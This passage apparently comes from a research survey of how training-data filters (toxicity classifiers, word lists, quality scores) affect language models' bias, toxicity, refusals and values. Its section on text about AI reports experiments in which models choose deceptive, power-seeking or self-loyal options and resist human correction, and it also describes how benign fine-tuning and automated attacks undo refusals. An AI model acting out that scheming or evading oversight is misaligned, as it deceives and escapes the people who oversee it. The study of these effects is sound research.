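$$z = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad P(\text{hateful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *n* is the number of words, *aᵢ* is the weight of the *i*-th word and *b* is a constant. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "the guards beat the prisoners" and "the prisoners beat the guards" score the same. Versions that also weigh short runs of adjacent words can score these two differently, but they can't connect a quotation to a condemnation three sentences later.

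The table shows what to expect when these filters meet three of the invented documents.

| Document | C4's word list | Perspective API | fastText hate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profane post defending the stammerer | Removes it | High score | High score |
| Court ruling that quotes the manifesto | Removes it if the quotation contains a listed word | Depends on the passage scored | Depends on the passage scored |
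| Courteous genocide-denial essay | Probably keeps it | Low score | Low score |

The profane post gets the highest toxicity score and the denial essay the lowest, although the essay is the only one of the three written to deceive. The post's high score fits Perspective's definition of toxicity, because the post is rude and might well make the mockers leave the discussion.

A word list can also remove an honest history and keep the denial essay. C4's list includes "nude", so the filter would drop the whole page if a historian recorded that camp guards made prisoners strip nude, while an essay denying that the camp existed might never use the word.

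### Quotations in court rulings

Whether the filter keeps the court ruling depends on how much text it scores at once. Suppose that a swear word has a weight of 40, all other words have a weight of 0, and *b* is −4 (these numbers are invented). An eight-word sentence that quotes one swear word scores 0.73. A 5,000-word ruling that quotes five of them scores less than 0.02.

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, found a similar effect in Toxigen, a more elaborate classifier. When they added the two sentences before and after each of the 5,000 sentences it rated most toxic, the average score fell by about 56 percentage points. Some of that drop may be correct, since the surrounding text can show that a sentence is a quotation. But scores also fell for sentences that were plainly toxic in context.

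The same team scored quotations from three US Supreme Court decisions with four classifiers.

| Decision | What the quoted sentence does | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | Says that the majority needs no protection from discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | Quotes a law that made interracial marriage a crime | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
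| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | Denies citizenship to the descendants of enslaved Africans | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The Court in *Loving* described the marriage law in order to strike it down, whereas the racist sentence in *Dred Scott* is the Court's own holding. All four classifiers score the *Loving* sentence higher, so no cut-off on any of them would remove the *Dred Scott* sentence and keep the one from *Loving*.

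Three chosen quotations are weak evidence, but the wider collection shows a related pattern. In civil rights cases, the share of sentences that classifiers rated toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970. Henderson and colleagues think that in many of these rulings, the courts quoted racist laws before overturning them.

They also raise a problem that a better filter would not solve. A model trains on a limited stretch of text at a time (512 tokens for the older model RoBERTa). If a quoted manifesto fills most of that stretch, the model learns from it as if nobody had condemned it. Longer stretches make this less likely.

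### Whose text the filters removed

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the documents that C4's word list had removed and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. The largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the documents. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets, and Deas and colleagues found that such classifiers work poorly on web pages, so the 42% may overstate how much ordinary writing in the dialect was lost.

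Dodge and colleagues found that, of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were most strongly linked with removal by C4's blocklist. In a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most removals in the sample were therefore the kind C4's developers wanted, but the blocklist also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. The researchers advise against using blocklists on web data.

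Classifiers can learn a similar bias from their training labels. An early version of Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem with identity terms to the training data, where most comments that named a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, give two reasons why toxicity filters can flag harmless text by or about minorities. Much abuse targets minorities, so filters learn to associate words for minorities with abuse, even if every label is correct. Annotators who don't know African American English also often mislabel it as toxic.

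The experiment used labelled comments to steer the language model GPT-2 away from toxic text, not to filter a corpus. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

Xu and colleagues also compared tweets in African American English with equivalents in White-aligned English. Before any steering, perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. Under the most extreme setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high. The paired tweets mean the same thing, so this gap comes from wording rather than intent.

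In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues removed C4 documents whose Perspective toxicity scores exceeded a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so over 99% of what the strictest filter removed was text that Perspective rated more likely harmless than toxic.

They trained a model on each version and tested how well it predicted Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people. The model trained on unfiltered C4 did almost equally well on actors and actresses, but filtering hurt predictions about actresses more. Among ethnic groups, predictions about Hispanic Americans worsened most, although they had been the best before filtering. Filtering also hurt predictions of tweets in African American English more than predictions of tweets in White-aligned English.

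Stranisci and Hardmeier also divided the named people in their samples by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", which includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
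| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| fastText | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Four of the five filters removed women's mentions more often than those of men from the same background, while Perspective showed little difference between the groups. Subject matter explains part of the gap. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it was not among the five most common for Western women in the whole sample. The two quality filters in the same experiment removed men's mentions more often.

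In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. One of these came from a review praising a lesbian character and a drag queen. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text could be lower.

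The same study reports that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how often the list removes text about either group.

A toxicity filter is not always the most likely reason that a group's language is rare in a corpus. For their harmless sentences containing queer slang, Veloso and colleagues compared the scores from Dolma's filters with how well a model trained on Dolma predicted each slang term. Toxicity scores had no significant relationship with the model's predictions, but the model did worse on terms whose sentences had low quality scores. The researchers suspect the quality filter, though informal writing might be harder to predict even without one.

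### How far the classifiers agree

If two classifiers reliably detected hostile intent, they would flag mostly the same sentences. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample, profanity-check flagged 35.8% of the 2,649 sentences that fastText flagged, and the two classifiers agreed on only about a quarter of the sentences that either one flagged.

Perspective flagged 459 sentences at a cut-off of 0.8. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of these, and fastText flagged 77%. The classifiers seem to agree on a small set of sentences and disagree about most of the rest.

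Perspective's scores have also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and it did not publish version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way.

Published figures for C4 differ even more. Welbl and colleagues report that 0.6% of its documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or above, while Longpre and colleagues report that 24% score above 0.5. Longpre's team used a version of C4 without the word-list filter, but that filter removed only 8% of documents, too few to explain the gap. Retraining of the toxicity classifier or a different way of scoring long documents might explain it.

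The meaning of a score is uncertain too. Jigsaw scaled the scores as if half of all text were toxic. In such a mixture, a score of 0.9 would ideally mean a 90% chance that the text is toxic. If only 1% of web text were toxic, the same evidence would imply a chance of about 8%:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.09, \qquad \frac{0.09}{1 + 0.09} \approx 0.08$$

Researchers have little time left to investigate these differences because Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can still study them.

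### Old newspapers and rewritten text

Toxicity classifiers trained on comments do worse on other genres. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues found Perspective inadequate for judging incivility in news (*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*). Historical text is even harder. Arnett, Jones and colleagues tried an existing classifier on old books and newspapers (*Toxicity of the Commons*, 2024), and it tended to give higher scores to text with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". In one newspaper collection, the word "bitch" always referred to a female dog or other animal.

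They therefore built their own classifier, Celadon. It rates text from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias about race, gender, religion and disability. A text gets 0 if it mentions violence or a stereotype objectively, and 3 if it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. The human annotators ignored slurs and other offensive words so that the ratings would reflect what a text conveys. On this scale, the profane post should score 0.

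The team trained Celadon on ratings from Llama 3.1, which it chose after comparing several language models with human ratings of about 15 passages. Llama was highly sensitive to any description of violence, so the court ruling might still receive some toxicity points for its subject. Celadon matched Llama's exact race rating for 95% of test passages. But about 93% of the training passages had a race rating of 0, so a classifier that always output 0 would do almost as well. When the team gave more weight to the rarer ratings, accuracy fell to 73%.

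Arnett and colleagues did not want to delete much text, because historical material is scarce. They added up the five ratings, attached a content warning to texts with moderate totals and had Llama rewrite those that totaled 7 or more. A manifesto that called for the murder of one ethnic group could get 3 for race and 3 for violence. With a total of 6, it would get a warning but would not be rewritten.

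Rewriting can also misrepresent the original text. When a passage contained nothing but hatred, Llama sometimes turned it into an argument against hatred. A model trained on that version could learn, for example, that a racist editorial from 1890 argued for tolerance.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, try to keep the original meaning. They ask a language model to rewrite a toxic text and compare its word choices, step by step, with those of a smaller model trained on hate speech. Where the smaller model favours a word much more strongly, their method makes that word less likely. They generate several rewrites this way and choose the one with the highest value of

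$$\lambda\,(1 - t) + (1 - \lambda)\,s$$

where *t* is the rewrite's toxicity score, *s* is its similarity in meaning to the original, and *λ* is usually 0.5.

The toxicity score comes from Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in its documentation that it treats profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". The formula therefore rewards removing the swearing from the post that defends the stammerer. It would also reward turning a crude denial of genocide into a courteous one that keeps the meaning but drops the insults.

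Models that Shao and colleagues trained further on the rewritten text produced much less toxic output, but their writing was more repetitive and less fluent. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetoric. They relied mainly on automatic measures, so nobody knows how often rewriting has this effect. The loss would matter for the profane post, because the writer takes the victim's side by expressing anger.

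### Wording, missing context and disagreement

An error comes from wording if the score changes when the words change but the meaning doesn't. Hartmann and colleagues cite an insult that Perspective scored at 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. The penalties for dialect and for harmless uses of identity terms are also wording errors, as is the error about the dog in the old newspaper. Developers can reduce such errors with more varied examples and annotators who know the language.

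Other errors arise because the same words mean different things in different settings. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective tends to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hate speech. Sometimes the missing context is elsewhere on the page. The ruling condemns the manifesto it quotes, and the forum thread shows that the profane writer is answering bullies, so a filter able to interpret the whole page could use that context. But a crawl rarely records whether the person using a reclaimed slur belongs to the group it targets.

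People also disagree about harm when they read the same text. The two students who judged the flagged sentences disagreed on 15% of them. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed with Perspective on comments it rated 90% likely to be toxic. Participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, other things being equal. If 30% of other participants rated a comment as toxic, about 41% of LGBTQ+ participants would. Improving a classifier can't remove this disagreement, so developers have to decide whose judgment the filter should follow.

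The denial essay, by contrast, states its full argument, and most readers who know the history would agree that it is harmful. Filters that look for hostile words miss it because it contains few, and recognising the deception requires knowing that the genocide happened.

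## How filtering changes the values a model shows

A model that trains on the genocide-denial essay won't necessarily deny genocides, and one that trains on the court ruling won't necessarily condemn murder. A text's effect on a model is separate from how harmful the text looks. To measure it, researchers have to train models with and without the text and compare their behaviour. If *B(D)* is some measure of behaviour after training on a corpus *D*, the effect of a set of texts *T* in that corpus is

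$$\Delta(T) = B(D) - B(D \setminus T)$$

where $D \setminus T$ is the corpus without those texts.

A filter's effect also depends on what replaces the removed texts and on what happens after pretraining. Fine-tuning can shrink, widen or reverse a difference between two pretrained models. A filter can improve one aspect of a model's behaviour and worsen another. These aspects include how often the model writes toxic text, how well it recognises toxic text, how often it complies with harmful requests, and which option it picks in a moral dilemma.

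### Toxic output after quality and toxicity filtering

Besides scoring documents, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on a version of C4 or the Pile that differed in one respect. Four quality cut-offs removed between 9% and 54% of C4, and five cut-offs on Perspective toxicity score removed between 2% and 39%. They also reversed each filter, removing the highest-quality or the least toxic documents.

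Toxic output was measured by having each model continue toxic prompts, harmless prompts and prompts designed to elicit bias about gender, race and religion, then scoring the continuations with Perspective. Recognition of toxic text was measured by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text and testing it on new ones. The table shows average percentage changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

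| Version of C4 | Data kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest quality filter | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Strictest quality filter | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Highest-quality text removed | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Toxicity cut-off 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity cut-off 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity cut-off 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
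| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

Quality filtering improved question answering but increased toxic output. Toxicity filtering greatly reduced toxic output but made the models worse at answering questions and recognising toxicity. One caption in the paper states that quality filtering also reduced toxicity recognition, but the main text and most of the figures show an increase.

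The quality scores of toxic documents may explain part of the rise in toxic output, but not all of it. In C4, highly toxic documents had above-average quality scores, so a quality filter could increase the share of toxic text in the training data. Removing the highest-quality text should then have made the model less toxic, but toxic output rose by 9.7%, about as much as under the strictest quality filter.

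One possible reason is that texts with opposite effects can both get high quality scores. Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile. Toxic output fell by 6.2% when they removed books and rose by about 4% when they removed Wikipedia, which made up only 2% of the data. Both sources score near the top for quality, so the effect of removing high-scoring text depends on how much of it resembles an encyclopedia and how much resembles a novel.

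Chance may also play a part. All five models in the quality experiment produced more toxic output than the model trained on unfiltered C4, which could happen if that one model's score was unusually low. The paper reports two sets of results for unfiltered C4. The rate of toxic output on the bias prompts is 3.4% in the set used for the quality comparison and 3.9% in the set used for the toxicity comparison. With the second set, the increases of 9.6% and 9.7% shrink to about 4% each. The evidence that quality filtering makes models more toxic is therefore much weaker than the evidence that toxicity filtering makes them less toxic.

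The toxicity scores come from Perspective, so a model would count as toxic if it wrote posts like the one defending the stammerer, but not if it wrote courteous genocide denial. None of these figures measures whether quality filtering makes a model more willing to deceive.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers use pretraining to build a model's ability to recognise toxicity and deal with toxic output later. An earlier paper, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), gives a reason for caution. It reports that further pretraining on selected text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still lead them to produce it. It suggests that models may memorise toxic examples or that such examples may be especially hard to unlearn.

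### Adding hostile text on purpose

A developer who plans to suppress toxicity after pretraining might benefit from adding toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team that built DCLM) tested this on models with one billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often hateful discussions. They varied 4chan's share of the data from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points and did two training runs for each share.

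Their reasoning starts from how a language model represents concepts. Inside the model, a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is independent of all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. If the direction for toxicity overlapped with the one for medical vocabulary, pushing the model away from toxicity would also damage its medical writing. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

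For the larger models, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads, the components that relate each token to the tokens before it. The classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for models trained with 25% 4chan data than for those trained with none, but more heads reached high accuracy.

They then tried several ways to reduce toxic output. Steering shifts the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference tuning trains it to favour better answers over worse ones. The table shows how toxic the model's continuations of prompts about minorities and other groups were, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also shows loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

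| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

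The model with 4chan data is more toxic before treatment but less toxic after every treatment, though supervised fine-tuning leaves the two models almost equally toxic. Weak steering makes the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering makes the C4 model, and damages its predictions far less. Strong steering multiplies the 4chan model's perplexity by about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the C4 model.

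The benefit generally peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the data, and steered models became more toxic again above that share. The highest share of harmful text found in the corpus audits was 4.7%, and that audit used a broad criterion that produced many false alarms. The experiment therefore tested a much larger share than a quality filter is likely to let through by accident. 4chan posts also differ from C4 pages in register and subject, so hostility may not be the only cause of the effect.

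The results on deliberate attacks are less certain. Li and colleagues used an automated method to find prompts that would make the models give harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the C4 model and 38.5% against the model with 4chan data, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

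### Training only on the safest text

Refusing harmful requests is a different behaviour from avoiding toxic language. Maini and colleagues studied refusal in models with 1.7 billion parameters. The web pages in their training mix came from FineWeb-Edu, so even the baseline model was trained on web text that had passed a quality filter. They fine-tuned every model the same way, including on examples of refusing harmful requests, and all the models then refused almost every harmful request.

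They then fine-tuned the models again on school mathematics problems. The problems are harmless, but training on them is known to weaken refusals learned earlier. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this last step. From the third row down, each version adds to the one above it.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original mix | 38.8% |
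| Only text at safety level 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text at levels 1–3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on text at levels 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons based on the same harmful text | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text complied more often than the baseline. Maini and colleagues suggest that it never learned how to respond to harmful material because it had not encountered any.

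The filter also removed much more than texts with bad values. A filter that keeps only text suitable for children would remove the court ruling and probably the page about the Duluth lynchings, so the model would lose examples of people condemning violence along with examples of people promoting it. This result is therefore evidence against removing a sensitive subject, not against removing texts that endorse harm.

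The improvements in the last three rows came from rewritten or invented text. The rewritten version of the Duluth page, for example, is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was and why it was wrong. The refusals are even closer to the behaviour being tested. These rows show that explicit guidance in pretraining can help, but not that a model benefits from abusive text that comes without explanation.

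Another method keeps harmful text but labels it during pretraining by inserting a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages, taking up 5% of their length. When the model later generates text, a search procedure repeatedly discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Combined with the other additions, this reduced successful requests to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the marker only during fine-tuning.

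### Filtering compared with written reflections

Minder and colleagues compared removing harmful text with adding comments on it. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from the Dolma 3 mix. For the filtered model, they left flagged documents in place but did not train the model to predict them, which affected 5.5% of the tokens.

For another model, the researchers had a language model add short reflections to all the flagged documents and a random sample of harmless ones, about a tenth of the documents in total. Each reflection comments in the first person on the passage before it, guided by a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and human dignity. The reflections made up 0.55% of the training tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models in the same way, on conversations written to follow the constitution.

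The team tested the models on 678 scenarios, each with four options, only one of which followed the constitution. The model trained with reflections throughout pretraining chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the unmodified model. In a separate set of dilemmas about AI systems, it chose risky actions, such as deception or seeking power, 18.2 percentage points less often. But the unmodified model did best in the category about resisting human correction.

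Filtering did not shift the model's priorities as reflections did. When the team ranked 16 values by how often each model's choices favoured them, the filtered and unmodified models both put learning and creativity first and privacy and freedom last, while the model with reflections put truthfulness and justice first. These rankings are rough, and with only 16 values, no model's agreement with the constitution differed significantly from chance.

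The team also ran the experiment with smaller models of 1.7 billion parameters. On the constitution test, the filtered model scored 30%, the unmodified one 26% and the one with reflections 37%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering helped slightly at best.

This is a weak test of removing harmful values, because the safety classifier removed a great deal of harmless text about sensitive subjects from the training data and may have missed some text that endorsed harm.

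A variation of the experiment on the smaller models gives better evidence that learning from harmful text helps. Minder and colleagues kept the reflections but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents around them. The resulting model scored close to the unmodified model on the constitution test. The same happened when neutral summaries replaced the reflections, or when the reflections were written in the third person. The reflections seemed to work only when the model learned both the harmful text and a first-person judgment of it, although the differences between models at this size were small.

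Most of the benefit appeared only after fine-tuning. At the end of pretraining, the larger model with reflections scored 52.1% on the constitution test, compared with 49.3% for the unmodified model, a gap that could be due to chance. A study of pretrained models alone could therefore miss an effect that emerges once fine-tuning connects the assistant's role to what the model learned earlier.

### Text about AI systems

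Text that is harmless to readers can still affect a model's choices. A well-written story about a computer that lies to avoid being switched off may contain no insults, so quality and toxicity filters would probably keep it. But a model trained on many such stories could learn that lying is how an AI system behaves.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the training text came from DCLM, which had already passed a quality filter. For one model, the team used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI and hostile fictional machines. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which they replaced with other documents from the same corpus to keep the total the same.

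The team trained two other models on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, with the synthetic documents making up about 1% of the data. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The team gave each model scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before fine-tuning.

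| Training data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would pick the good option 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model preferred it only slightly. Removing text about AI strengthened this preference, but adding good examples had a much larger effect. That effect was just as strong on scenarios the team had written no documents for, so the model had not simply memorised answers. However, all the questions came from the same language model, and a choice between two written options may not predict what a model would do on a real task.

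This experiment is the strongest evidence here that removing text can improve a model's choices. But its blocklist removed text by subject, not stance, so fair and favourable discussion of AI was lost along with frightening stories. The experiment therefore does not show what a filter for stance would do.

The differences partly survived fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fine-tuned unfiltered model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that such stories may make the behaviour easier to correct later, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan.

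The two studies that added guidance found different effects from adding it late. Tice and colleagues obtained most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that reflections added only at the end helped models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers, but did not change the models' values. The studies used different texts, models and tests, so it is unclear why their results differ.

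### Removing knowledge and removing dispositions

The unfiltered model in *Alignment Pretraining* came from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), which filtered pretraining data to keep particular knowledge out of a model. There is good reason to expect filtering to work better on knowledge than on a disposition, such as a willingness to deceive.

Detailed instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen appear in relatively few documents, and a model can't easily work them out from novels or news reports. If a filter removes nearly all those documents, the model will lack the knowledge unless someone supplies it later. Deception, by contrast, appears in novels, histories, court reports and advice about fraud. A model can learn what deception looks like from texts that condemn it, and a few examples in a prompt or in fine-tuning may be enough to make the model deceive.

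Training only on the safest text did not make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. This may be because a model can comply with a harmful request without having read abuse, since following instructions is a general ability. To refuse, it must distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, and a filter that removes harmful subjects also removes examples that could help it do so.

The results on text about AI suggest an exception. A model's expectations of how an AI assistant behaves may depend mainly on text about AI, which a blocklist can find. Filtering may therefore change dispositions learned from text on a narrow subject, but have less effect on general traits such as cruelty or dishonesty.

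### Whether larger models still need quality filters

These questions would matter less if developers stopped filtering for quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. A language check kept 28% of the text, a set of rules modelled on RefinedWeb kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1%.

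They then trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times. Models trained on the unfiltered sample did worst when little computing power was used, but those with 330 million parameters or more eventually beat models trained on any of the five filtered versions. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic corpus, so the unfiltered sample gave better results even on educational pages that a quality filter had selected.

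A likely reason is that the filters left very little to learn from. The DCLM-Baseline version contained only about 14 million tokens, so a large model soon learned all it could from them. Poor text could still be useful, since even a document with its words in random order shows which words tend to occur together. When Mohri and colleagues added such documents, models with 330 million parameters eventually did better than they had without them, except with the largest amount of shuffled text.

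They predict that, for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this would be enough to train a model with roughly 700 trillion parameters on the whole pool once. Quality filters will therefore remain useful to any developer with much less computing power. The prediction is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

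The study measured predictions and performance on standard tasks, not values. Removing quality filters would bring back forum posts, adverts and badly written advice, including both abuse and the post that defends the stammerer, so the harmful share of the data could rise or fall.

Mohri and colleagues also say that false content could still do damage if it looks identical to high-quality data, but they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. The genocide-denial essay is an example of such content.

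### Is blindness to values a defect?

One view is that developers should remove harmful text before training because later corrections are fragile. The strictest toxicity filter halved toxic output, and removing text about AI led models to make better choices. Refusals learned in fine-tuning can disappear after further training on harmless data. Minder and colleagues found that training on chemistry lessons raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in a small amount of safety data prevented this, but someone who downloads an open model doesn't have to include it.

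The other view is that a model has to learn about harm to recognise and avoid it. Toxicity filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity, and adding 4chan posts to the training data made toxic output easier to suppress. Reflections on harmful documents did little unless the model learned from the documents themselves.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments filtered text by toxicity scores, a safety scale that mixes subject with stance, and a blocklist of topics, but never by what the text endorsed. A filter for stance could keep the court ruling, so the model would still learn what incitement looks like. The theory behind the 4chan experiment suggests that the model might lose something without sincere examples, but nobody has trained the models needed to test this.

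The choice also depends on who will control the finished model. A company that offers a model only through its own service can apply steering to every answer, so it may accept a more toxic pretrained model that is easier to control. If it releases the model's weights, anyone can switch the steering off. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model's toxicity score would then be 49.5 instead of 41.4.

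The possible benefits of training on some harmful text are a poor defence of filters that ignore values. In these experiments, the benefits came from a chosen amount of hostile text, or from rewriting, labels and comments. A quality filter adds no such context, and nobody chooses how much hostile text it keeps.

Developers who want to keep harmful text for these purposes must usually find it first. Maini and colleagues had to identify unsafe passages before they could rewrite or label them, and Minder and colleagues needed the same kind of classifier to ensure that every flagged document received a reflection. A quality score can't identify harmful text, whether developers want to remove it or use it to teach a model what is wrong with it.

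## Quality scores in the choice of fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so developers can examine it more closely. Each example usually pairs an instruction with an answer that the model learns to imitate. Because the instruction is known, a filter for this data can check whether the answer is right and would help the person who asked, which is an advantage over filters for web pages.

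### How developers score answers

The simplest method is to have a language model rate each answer. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. ChatGPT rated the answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, from 0 to 5, and the team kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 rated answers from models fine-tuned on this subset above those from models fine-tuned on all of Alpaca. Three people compared 160 pairs of answers and preferred the one from the model trained on the subset in 63 cases and the other model's in 33, with 64 ties. The models trained on the subset did slightly worse on the MMLU exam questions.

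The rating prompt contains the phrase "according to the [dimension] of the response", where "[dimension]" is a blank for the rating criterion. The team filled in "accuracy" for their main experiments, but the blank could also take a word such as "harmlessness".

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT gave most answers similar scores when it rated them one at a time. They therefore had it rewrite the answers to 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times, making them more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed, and then rank all six versions of each answer together. The ranking prompt lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". A smaller model learned to predict the resulting scores and could then rate a large pool. The "alignment" in the title means skill at following instructions, which the team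 measured with MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers in conversations on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding.

Another method uses a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number for each answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred one. The training formula is the one in *QuRating*, where a larger lead in score means a higher probability of being preferred.

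Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, used both methods on two open collections of about a million examples each, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk. For conversations with several turns, a language model gave a rating from 0 to 5. For single exchanges, they used

$$\Delta r = r(\text{answer}) - r(\text{reference answer})$$

where *r* is the reward model's score and the reference is another language model's answer to the same instruction. The subtraction keeps an answer from scoring well merely because its question tends to attract high scores. A separate classifier labelled each example as safe or unsafe, but the team's first selection recipe used only the quality of the instruction and the score of the answer.

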